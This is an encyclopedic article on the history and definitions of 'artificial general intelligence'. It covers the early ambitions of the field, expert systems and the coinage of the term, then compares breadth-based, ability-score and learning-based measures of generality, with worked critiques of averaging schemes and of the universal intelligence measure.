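# Narrow and general intelligence: what "AGI" adds to "AI", and whether human experts are general

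## How the word "general" came to be added to "artificial intelligence"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an artificial intelligence (AI) with something like the range of a human mind. A narrow AI, such as a chess program, is built for one task or a small family of tasks and can do little else. Researchers disagree about how to define AGI, which matters because the term now influences a great deal of investment. It came into use only in the early 2000s, about half a century after "artificial intelligence". By then, people had largely stopped using the older term to mean something as ambitious as it first described.

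### The ambition of 1956

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for a two-month study by ten men at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. They started from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. This conjecture was not limited to any one subject. The four wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves, and they thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer. They saw their inability to write programs that made full use of existing computers as a bigger obstacle than the computers' speed and memory.

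A year later the word "general" appeared in the name of a program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in 1957. The textbook chapter *GPS* describes the idea as a single program that could solve any problem, given a suitable description of it. The user had to supply a starting expression, a target expression and a list of permitted rules for changing one expression into another. The program then searched for a chain of rules that led from start to target, breaking the goal into subgoals on the way. A proof in formal logic fits this form well, with the premises as the start, the theorem as the target and the rules of inference as the permitted changes. When the subject changed, the user replaced the expressions and the rules, but the part of the program that handled goals stayed the same.

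Simon drew large conclusions from such work. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2020) quotes his 1957 lecture on machines that think, learn and create, which he and Newell published the next year. They wrote that in "a visible future" the range of problems these machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of "doing any work a man can do", but no such machine existed by 1985. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry in an online catalogue of AI forecasts, traces the 1965 prediction to his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, while *This week in The History of AI* traces it to another of his books, *The New Science of Management Decision*.

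Simon compared machines with human workers, whom he assumed to be general. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, discusses a 1960 essay in which Simon asked what people would still do better than machines. Simon listed first the use of the brain as "a flexible general-purpose problem-solving device", then the flexible use of the senses and hands, and then the use of legs to travel over rough ground to wherever the worker was needed. Langlois argues that building machines to do one well-defined thing very well would still make economic sense even if the technical limits on AI were lifted. On this view, a market with a fine division of labour will tend to demand narrow machines.

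### Expert systems and the narrowing of "AI"

John McCarthy, listed first on the Dartmouth proposal, noticed early that the field was drifting from its aim. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, a draft of his lecture for the Turing Award in computer science, McCarthy (1971) observed that much research had gone into programs for particular activities, such as playing chess or proving theorems, and into particular mechanisms, such as search or learning. He thought this work worthwhile, but he also asked for "a general artificial intelligence that can tackle any problem doable by a human", a problem he judged far from solved. His phrase contains the same three words as the later term "artificial general intelligence", in a different order.

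He did not publish the lecture at the time. McCarthy (1986) returned to it under the same title, *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, and found the problem "almost as unsolved as ever". He thought GPS had failed as a general problem solver because problems do not in general consist of turning one expression into another, and because most of the knowledge people use to reach their goals is hard to write down as rules for such transformations. As symptoms of the problem, he noted that a small addition to the idea behind a program often forced a complete rewrite, and that no one knew how to build a store of common sense that every program could use, covering such things as what happens when you move an object, what a man can be expected to know about his family, and how buying and selling work.

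Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford drew a different lesson from the weakness of general methods. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) held that a program's power to solve problems comes mainly from specialist knowledge and only secondarily from the generality of its reasoning method. He quoted a 1971 paper in which he and two colleagues had called general problem-solvers too weak a basis for high-performance systems. They argued that even human beings, the best general problem-solvers we know, are weak and shallow outside their specialties. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert algebraist as well. The group therefore set out to copy specialists. Its first program, DENDRAL, inferred the structure of molecules from mass spectrometer readings (LittleSis). According to Feigenbaum, the standard response in 1967 was that this sounded like good chemistry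 but had no clear connection to AI. Ten years later, he could cite other researchers who described a paradigm shift toward his approach.

Programs of this kind came to be called expert systems. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) defines them as programs that "apply substantial knowledge of specific areas of expertise to the problem-solving process". Feigenbaum's example was PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disease at a hospital laboratory in San Francisco. Patients breathed in and out through a tube while an instrument measured the flow and volume of air, and PUFF inferred a diagnosis from the measurements and a few facts about the patient. Its knowledge of lungs consisted of 55 rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude this". One rule took an obstruction of the airways, a defect in how the lungs pass gas to the blood, and two high readings of lung volume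 as strong evidence of emphysema. The engineers developed the rules with a single specialist by working through a hundred cases, running the program and correcting the rules whenever it made a mistake. This took less than 50 hours of his time. On 150 further cases, the program agreed with expert diagnosis between about 90 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on how exact a match the engineers required. The builders had chosen agreement with experts as their standard, although it does not guarantee that a diagnosis is correct.

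This method of building was somewhat general. To make PUFF, the engineers kept the reasoning machinery of MYCIN, an earlier program about infectious diseases, and replaced its rules on infections with rules on lungs. Yet each finished system was limited to its subject, and McCarthy showed that its knowledge was not very deep even there. MYCIN had many rules for inferring which bacterium was making a patient ill, but it could not represent the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow in the body. Programs of its type also could not follow the reasoning behind canned food. Such a program could be given the fact that a sealed container is sterile once all the bacteria in it are dead, and could apply it to listed bacteria one at a time. It could not work out that heating the sealed can would sterilise it, because that conclusion concerns all the bacteria inside, including those nobody has listed.

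Commercial interest exceeded what these limits justified. Bobrow and his co-authors complained in 1986 that the "flamboyant quality" of the terms "artificial intelligence" and "expert systems" had helped to raise unrealistic expectations. A slump in funding and confidence followed, one of several that the field calls AI winters. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), Musser quotes the researcher Ben Goertzel, who recalled that if you still talked of building real thinking machines in the 1990s, "people thought you were a nutcase". Meanwhile the label spread to increasingly modest products. By about 2000, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already so strong, why do we still refuse to call it AGI?", 2026), "artificial intelligence" covered chess programs, spam filters and the talking guides in shopping centres. People who still used the term as the Dartmouth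 authors had intended therefore needed another word.

### Two inventions of one term

The first person known to have used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" was Mark Gubrud, a physicist then at the University of Maryland. He was writing about the danger of an arms race in nanotechnology, not trying to rename the field of AI. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper for a conference on molecular manufacturing, he used the phrase for a second technology that could upset the military balance in much the same way. The paper defines advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that match or exceed the brain in speed and complexity, can gather general knowledge and draw conclusions from it, and can serve at almost any point where industry or the armed forces would otherwise have to rely on a human mind. The systems need not resemble a brain or be conscious.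 Gubrud cared about whether they could replace people in work as varied as running a mine, flying an aircraft and planning a battle. His definition does not cover how the machines would acquire their abilities.

Hardly anyone in AI noticed Gubrud's paper. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the term that caught on came from a search for a book title. In about 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a volume on approaches to powerful AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew was too controversial because it implied that everyone else's work was something less. He asked friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he liked the alternatives less. The book came out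 under that title in 2005, and he began to use the phrase more widely. According to Huxiu, "synthetic intelligence" was also a candidate, and the researchers Pei Wang, Peter Voss and Eliezer Yudkowsky took part in the discussion. The group learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

The two inventions of the term differ in meaning as well as date. In *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, Goldman (2025) reports Voss's account that the circle of the early 2000s had in mind a system that could learn to "reliably perform any cognitive task that a competent human can". Gubrud's description requires a machine to be usable in any job, so a system with a vast stock of skills that learned new ones only slowly might meet it but fail Voss's. Goldman also points out that it is hard to say who counts as a competent human. Some later definitions set a far higher bar by replacing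 the competent human with an expert in every task.

Goertzel also had to explain why a new term was necessary, since the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" in nearly the same sense. He had two objections to Kurzweil's term. The first was that the natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", and he thought calling existing programs weak needlessly insulted the people who had made them. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, was a strong chess player, for example. Kurzweil avoided the insult by contrasting strong AI with narrow AI, but Goertzel found that pairing awkward. The second objection was that philosophers already used the phrase differently. John Searle used "strong AI" for the thesis that a computer running the right program would really have a mind, which he wanted to attack, and "weak AI" for the modest view that computers are useful tools for studying minds. Neither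 thesis concerns the range of tasks a machine can do, since a program could in principle do all human work and still, if Searle is right, understand none of it.

Goertzel defended "AGI" by citing its plain connection with "AI" and its echo of psychology's g factor, the statistical factor that sums up the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. He conceded that "intelligence" is a poorly defined word, and Legg had helped to collect more than seventy definitions of it. He also conceded that "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general", since every real system has limits and handles some kinds of problem better than others. This second concession is more damaging, because "general" is the word meant to distinguish AGI from AI. Goertzel responded by treating generality as a matter of degree, and in a separate paper he gave a formal definition that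 distinguishes the generality of an intelligence from its amount. That approach is reasonable, but the word "general" alone does not specify how general a machine must be to count as AGI.

Common usage does not clearly separate how general an intelligence is from how capable it is. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI far more capable than people in most or all respects, and the early advocates of AGI expected AGI to lead to ASI. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". Gubrud had thought from the beginning that the gap was small, since a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would also never tire and could be copied without twenty years of schooling. If the gap is small, it is easy to treat the two as the same thing, and some writers do. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the website of the US Marine Corps University, introduces its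 subject as "superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence". Musser contrasts this with the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that level and generality are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and he counts the first large language models as general even though they could barely put a paragraph together.

### Language models, benchmarks and harnesses

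A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word of a passage. Musser explains that some researchers think this task is special, though it sounds as narrow as chess, because a model has to pick up grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world to predict text well, and people can then give it almost any request they can put into words. The leading systems of late 2026 are of this kind. They include Anthropic's Claude models, Google's Gemini models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September amid claims that AGI had arrived or was close. Researchers compare such systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers, and often include scores from people who have tried the same problems. During a test, a model runs inside a harness, the software that feeds it the task and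 manages its memory and tools, so the score measures the model and the harness together. The harness can make a large difference. Huxiu reports that Astra's results on one set of problems differed by 37 percentage points depending on the interface through which it worked.

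## General as performing well across many tasks

The plainest reading of "general" is breadth, or how many kinds of task a person or system can do. Breadth differs from level, which is how well the person or system does a task compared with other people. Most published definitions of AGI combine the two, but they disagree about how much of each to require and which people to compare against.

### A grid of breadth and level

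In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) classify AI systems on a grid by breadth and level of performance. One of the colleagues is Shane Legg, who had proposed the term AGI for Goertzel's book. The grid has a narrow column for systems with a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and a general column for systems that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

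Each row is a level of performance. Level 1 ("Emerging") means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Levels 2, 3 and 4 ("Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional") begin at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, and Level 5 ("Superhuman") means better than everyone. From Level 2 upwards, the comparison group contains only adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared with adults who are literate and fluent in English. To be rated at a given level in the general column, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks, and it may do better on some.

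Morris and her co-authors' examples show that performance and generality can vary independently. They place the chess computer Deep Blue at Level 4 and the newer chess engine Stockfish at Level 5, both as narrow systems. They class the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but only Level 1, since it wrote short essays and simple code competently but was weak at mathematics and at getting facts right. They put calculator software at Level 0 among narrow systems because they use that level for tools they do not count as AI. Judged on performance alone, a calculator would be at Level 5 with Stockfish, since it outperforms everyone at arithmetic.

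Morris and colleagues do not place a well-educated adult in their table, and it is hard to say where one belongs. An accountant who writes well, speaks one language and has never programmed is at or above the median of skilled people in accounting and perhaps in writing. She is unskilled, and therefore at Level 1, at translating Japanese, writing software or reading an X-ray. If the list of tasks contains many specialist skills, she is at Level 1 on most of them, and her overall rating is the same as ChatGPT's in 2023. If the list contains only things that nearly all adults do, such as following a conversation or planning a week, she may reach Level 2, although half of all skilled adults fall below the median on any one of these tasks. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that individual humans do not perform consistently across all possible tasks, but they still call humans generally intelligent.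 "Competent AGI", which they say best matches many earlier ideas of AGI, could therefore require more breadth than almost any single person has.

Whether a system counts as general depends heavily on the list of tasks. This definition doesn't specify that list or the share of it a system must pass, except that the share would be very high and probably below 100 per cent. Showing that a system falls short is easier than showing that it qualifies. An evaluator only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot, whereas a positive verdict requires a broad set of tests to which the testers keep adding new ones.

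### Were language models general in 2023?

In the same year, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made a bolder claim about the same chatbots in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argued that the most important parts of AGI had arrived, including generality, its key property. They listed five ways in which the models were general. The models could discuss any topic that people had written about online. They could do many kinds of task, such as summarising, translating and answering customers. Some could handle images and sound as well as text, and large models could converse in dozens of languages. Users could also give a model a new task just by describing it or showing it a few examples.

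The two authors considered the last of these the most important. Engineers choose a narrow system's tasks in advance and prepare labelled data for each, so a system trained on several such tasks is still narrow. A language model, by contrast, can attempt tasks that its designers never thought of. The authors compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was far slower and less reliable than its successors but was the first general-purpose electronic computer, because its users could program it. They conceded that the models invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes, but thought that fixing every flaw, including those that people share, would amount to building a superintelligence.

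The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernie Davis answered that this lowered the bar. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) points to criteria he had drawn up after consulting Goertzel and Legg, which included reliability. The models of the time could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess, although their training text presumably explained both. Marcus and Davis also rejected the idea that having many uses makes a system generally intelligent. Nobody calls the World Wide Web an AGI, although scientists built it to share papers and it turned out to be useful for shopping and much else.

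The objection is historically sound. Voss's account of what the early group meant includes the word "reliably", and Gubrud's machines had to be good enough to stand in for people in industry and war. The comparison with the web is weaker, because people use the web to do things and the web does not do them itself. The examples of failure also quickly became outdated. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus co-authored, gave the later model GPT-5 full marks for mathematics.

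Both sides accepted that the models of 2023 had breadth and many faults, and disagreed mostly about whether to call them "general". Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought breadth alone was enough, but Marcus did not. Morris and colleagues took a middle position. They agreed that generality is crucial but also required a measure of performance, so they classed the models as "Emerging AGI".

### Economically valuable work

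OpenAI's 2018 charter, which Morris and colleagues quote, sets a much higher bar. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" sets the breadth, with tasks counted by their value to the economy. "Outperform humans" sets the level of performance, presumably compared with people who do the work for a living. "Highly autonomous" means that the systems must also work largely without supervision. Morris and colleagues match this definition to their Level 4, three levels above where they put ChatGPT.

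Economic value has the advantage that economists already measure it, but it leaves out some things that people regard as part of intelligence. Emotional intelligence, for example, has no clear price, although it may contribute indirectly to success as a chief executive. A measure based on money earned would also miss systems that could do a job but are kept out of it by law or custom, so Morris and her co-authors prefer to define AGI by what a system could do. Conversely, Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

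It is also unclear what counts as "work". Much valuable work is physical, and on a literal reading a system without a body could fail the charter's test however well it reasoned. Morris and her co-authors doubt that OpenAI meant this, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. The fraction of "economically valuable work" that the same abilities cover can also change with prices, since a task's share of economic value may fall if machines make it cheap.

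### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by mental abilities instead of jobs, as an AI whose abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed over about a century by studying which test results tend to go together. They took ten broad abilities from the theory, gave each a weight of 10 per cent, and divided the points among narrower abilities. General knowledge, for example, gets two points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture.

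The tasks are mostly ones that an educated adult would find manageable. One common-sense question is what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. A working-memory task is to put a few nonsense words into alphabetical order. For long-term memory storage, the tester asks about the main conflict in a film that the system watched last weekend. The scheme specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so graders judge by hand whether a system can do them, and different graders may arrive at different scores. These are the published results for GPT-4, a model of 2023, and GPT-5, a model of 2025:

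| Ability (maximum 10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

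GPT-5's total is 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57. Each ability is worth at most ten points, so the total is also the average of the ten scores as percentages. Most of the gain over GPT-4 came from reasoning, mathematics, hearing, vision and writing. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, a deficit the authors compare to amnesia. Researchers use the term "jagged profile" for such a mix of very strong and very weak abilities, which differs from the mix found in people.

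Unlike an ordinary average, a geometric mean does not let strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. It is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes the result zero. By that measure GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score 0 per cent. If GPT-5 had scored one point out of ten for memory storage and the same as before on everything else, its ordinary average would have risen from 57 to 58 per cent, and its geometric mean from zero to about 49 per cent.

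Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, builds a criticism of the published score on this difference. He argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area, and that the ordinary average therefore overstates progress. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at p = −1 the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. As p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores. Fourati proposes averaging M(p) over p from −1 to 1, which gives 7 per cent for GPT-4 and 24 per cent for GPT-5.

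His exact figures deserve little weight. He reports a geometric mean of 16 per cent for GPT-5, but the true value is zero. He avoided that result by replacing a zero score with a tiny positive number, and if that number were a thousand times smaller, the 16 per cent would fall to about 8. He also gives GPT-5's ordinary average as 58 per cent, one point above the current published table. He notes in support of his measure that 24 per cent is close to GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 per cent. But a share of puzzles solved and an average of human proficiency are different quantities, and a different range for p would have changed the 24 per cent.

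His general point still holds, because any choice of average assumes something about how abilities work together. The ordinary average treats generality as a total, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, while the geometric mean treats every ability on the list as indispensable. Hendrycks and colleagues describe cases that fall between the two. Users make up for a model's missing long-term memory by pasting entire codebases or documents into its working memory, which helps with some tasks but not with work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context. They warn that a system scoring 90 per cent overall but zero on memory storage would be badly impaired, and they recommend reporting the whole profile with the score.

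The strict averages are also flawed, because they depend on how finely one divides the list of abilities. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, a one-point test within on-the-spot reasoning that involves working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. When Fourati applied a weighted geometric mean inside that category, GPT-5's reasoning score fell from 70 to 19 per cent, and it would have been zero if he had not used a tiny positive number in place of zero. A long enough list of abilities will contain a zero for almost anyone. A person deaf from birth might score close to zero for auditory processing, but it would be absurd to conclude that she has no general intelligence.

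Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, avoid the choice by not calculating a single score. Their framework, also from Google DeepMind, has ten faculties: perception; generation of speech, text or action; attention; learning; memory; reasoning; metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking); executive functions such as planning; problem solving; and social cognition. Testers would give the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and a large sample of people, under the same conditions, and report the percentage of people each system outperformed on each faculty. They say a system has a significant weakness if it falls below the human median on any faculty. This amounts to judging the system by its lowest score, the strictest rule in Fourati's family.

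The paper profiles only imaginary systems, so the framework does not yet show how general any real system is. The authors find that good tests are largely missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also choose to test the whole system, including its tools, and admit that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

### Which humans?

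Every definition so far compares machines with people, but not with the same people. The charter compares them with workers across most of the economy. Morris and her co-authors compare a system with the skilled practitioners of each task, so it must match the median translator at translation, the median programmer at programming and so on, though no individual does all of these. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system with one well-educated adult. They explicitly reject a yardstick that combines the knowledge and skills of all educated people, which they call superhuman, and want AGI to mean "human-level AI, not economy-level AI".

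Hendrycks and his co-authors define AGI as matching a well-educated adult. But they explain that a score of 100 per cent on their test represents a highly proficient person who has mastered all the tested abilities, and that a college degree would not be enough. Many graduates would lose points on calculus, art history or keeping a musical beat. A real well-educated adult would therefore probably score below 100 per cent, although the published tables contain no human scores to show by how much.

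Burnell and colleagues would collect human scores from a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Their approach also produces a composite person, though less obviously. They describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of the people would be above the median on all ten, so an AI that met this standard would be more of an all-rounder than most of them. If the faculties varied independently, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. In reality, the correlation behind the g factor raises the share. With bell-shaped scores and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, it would be one in eleven.

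Whether a system counts as general can thus depend on whom it is compared with. A system may pass a test of breadth against an individual because it knows more about law, chemistry and medieval history combined than any one adult, yet still be worse than the specialist in each subject. It may also beat specialists at many tasks but lack something that every adult has, such as a memory of last week.

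### The claim that AI is already at human level

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) judge AI against an individual person and conclude that current AI meets that standard. According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they start from an informal definition of general intelligence as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They assume that people have general intelligence, and set aside the view that nobody does. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but hold that a human clearly falls on one side of it and a pocket calculator on the other.

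We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, and Chen and his co-authors argue that we should judge machines the same way. As Johnson summarises the article for the University of California, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They argue that the leading language models reach the first two tiers, and that the third cannot be a requirement for general intelligence because few humans reach it. They add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than these models have provided.

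The argument works well against anyone who demands that an AGI equal all experts combined, because no person would pass. It is weaker as evidence that the models meet the authors' own definition. That definition covers almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, most of which are ordinary, while the second tier consists largely of difficult ones. In people, success at difficult tasks is good evidence of ability at ordinary ones, because human abilities tend to be correlated. A doctoral student in physics, for example, can almost certainly remember yesterday's conversation. This inference can fail for a machine, as it does for GPT-5, which got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who were friendly to the idea that AGI already exists, had made a similar point about professional examinations. A person who passes a law examination usually has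 a range of related skills, but a model trained on such questions may not.

This also explains why we need less evidence to call a person generally intelligent. We already know a great deal about which other abilities accompany the few we see in a person. For AI systems, testers have to check the ordinary abilities directly and measure how large the gaps still are in the systems of late 2026. The size of a gap is also open to dispute. In the Daily Nous discussion, David Duffy likened a language model's lack of recall to Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and argued that people with such deficits may still be generally intelligent. He seems right about the patients, but memory contributes to a very large number of everyday tasks, so a system without it could fail a definition that counts tasks and pass one that counts abilities.

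Other critics deny that behaviour could settle the question. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in the same discussion, objected that a gigantic table listing a reply to every possible input could pass any typed test without having any intelligence. On his view, it is not a bias to treat the fact that a human brain produced an answer as evidence about what lies behind it. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that the known mechanism by which language models generate text already explains their behaviour, so there is no need to infer understanding. He would accept AGI only on evidence that a system's known mechanism cannot fully explain what it does.

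Maudlin's example shows that a system can behave intelligently without being intelligent in the sense of having a certain inner process. This does not count against definitions like that of Morris and her co-authors, which deliberately concern only what a system can do. Vannacci's condition seems too strict, since a complete science of the brain would presumably explain human behaviour by a known mechanism, and people would still be intelligent.

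Gary Marcus, with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, raised an objection more closely tied to performance. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus argues that claims like this one confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with real-world flexibility, which in his view has always been central to the idea of AGI. Better tests could answer this objection because it is about evidence.

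Critics also objected to the terms. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, notes that the four authors slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". This matters because readers may associate the second term with a far higher standard, such as OpenAI's. In the Daily Nous discussion, Daniel Story found a related inconsistency. The authors define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it anthropocentric bias when critics ask for abilities that involve the human body. They could fix this by restricting the definition to non-physical tasks, as Morris and her co-authors do, but their claim would then be narrower.

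Chen and his co-authors also answer the objection that language models need far more data than children do to learn a concept. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery is just as good a player as one who took one year. This is correct about how well a system performs, and also about how wide a range of tasks it can perform, if we count only the tasks it can do now. But it does not answer people who use "general" to mean able to learn new tasks quickly.

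## General as being able to learn new tasks

Some researchers define generality as adaptability, which is how quickly and from how little experience a person or system learns a new task. For example, if two chess masters play equally well, the one who learned faster is more likely to master Go. A system can perform a wide range of tasks and still have little adaptability.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, ask whether a young child, who can do far less than an adult but learns fast, is as intelligent as the adult. They answer that solving a hard problem immediately depends on experience, and that almost anything can solve it eventually by trying enough possibilities. In their view, intelligence is the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows.

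In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) traces the idea of intelligence as skill at particular tasks to Marvin Minsky, who in 1968 defined AI by tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. He traces the idea of intelligence as the ability to learn new tasks to Alan Turing, who in 1950 compared a child's brain to a notebook with many blank sheets, and to John McCarthy, who wanted machines to do tasks nobody had prepared them for.

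### Adding up rewards over every possible environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter looked for what the many existing definitions of intelligence had in common, and settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions. After each action, it receives an observation and a reward from the environment. The reward is a number showing how well it is doing. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins the coins if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good learner notices after some rounds and changes its guess. The agent isn't told the rules, so it has to learn them from the rewards.

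Their measure combines an agent's results in all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments where this total cannot exceed 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. Σ means adding up the results over every environment that a computer could simulate, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's "universal intelligence".

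The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. Each extra bit of program length halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts for 1/1,024 and one with 20 bits for about a millionth. Some weighting like this is necessary because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58.

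The measure puts narrow systems near the bottom. Deep Blue collects a high reward in chess and almost none elsewhere, and chess gets little weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which action earned the most reward after each observation would outrank Deep Blue, because it exploits simple regularities almost everywhere. That learner would still fail at a game that rewards the agent for doing the opposite of what it did last time, since its table doesn't record its previous action. A learner that remembers two steps back can master this game. Speed also matters because the reward halves each round, so an agent that takes ten rounds to work out the rule has almost nothing left to gain.

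No one can calculate Υ exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment would require ruling out every shorter program, including those that keep running with no sign of whether they will stop. Turing proved that no general procedure can determine whether a program will stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore call the measure only asymptotically computable, meaning that estimates can approach the true value with more calculation. Legg and Hutter accept this and describe their work as a definition of intelligence rather than a test of it.

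### The choice of reference machine

A more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter fix the language by choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs. Changing the machine adds at most a constant to any program's length, the length of a translator from one language to the other. They regard this as nearly harmless, which is true when measuring the complexity of a very long string. But the weights in their formula are powers of two, so a 100-bit translator can multiply an environment's weight by as much as 2¹⁰⁰.

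*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of reference machine can distort the scores. Suppose an agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", where the reward is always 1, or to "hell", where it is always 0. Some reference machines give this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. An agent whose first action leads to heaven then scores above 0.999, and any other agent scores below 0.001, however well it would do in other environments. A different reference machine could swap the two actions and reverse the ranking.

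AIXI, a theoretical agent, provably gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. On a different machine, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and a policy of doing nothing can score close to the maximum. Experience does not always correct the bias introduced by a poor choice of machine. A system that only predicts will see its mistakes and recover, so the bias causes only a limited number of errors. But an agent that wrongly believes an action leads to the lowest possible reward forever may never try it, and so never discover the mistake.

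Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and a measure based on an ordinary programming language would probably still rank Deep Blue below a simple learner. But they know of no principled way to say which machines are natural. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine still leaves the standard to be chosen. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the idea of judging decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor altogether. The measure captures what it means to adapt to anything, but it cannot rank two real systems until someone chooses which environments matter most.

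### Skill compared with what it cost to learn

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thinks that human intelligence is itself specialised and that a useful measure of intelligence has to name the range of tasks it covers. He therefore openly chooses the tasks that matter to people.

Chollet's main complaint is that developers can "buy" skill, either by building the answers into a program, as the makers of Deep Blue largely did, or by supplying unlimited practice. He imagines a program that stores a good response to every situation it has met and, when something new comes up, copies the response to the nearest match. With enough data it could play any video game well, but it would never get better at handling unfamiliar situations. His real-world example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It played only a restricted version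 of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

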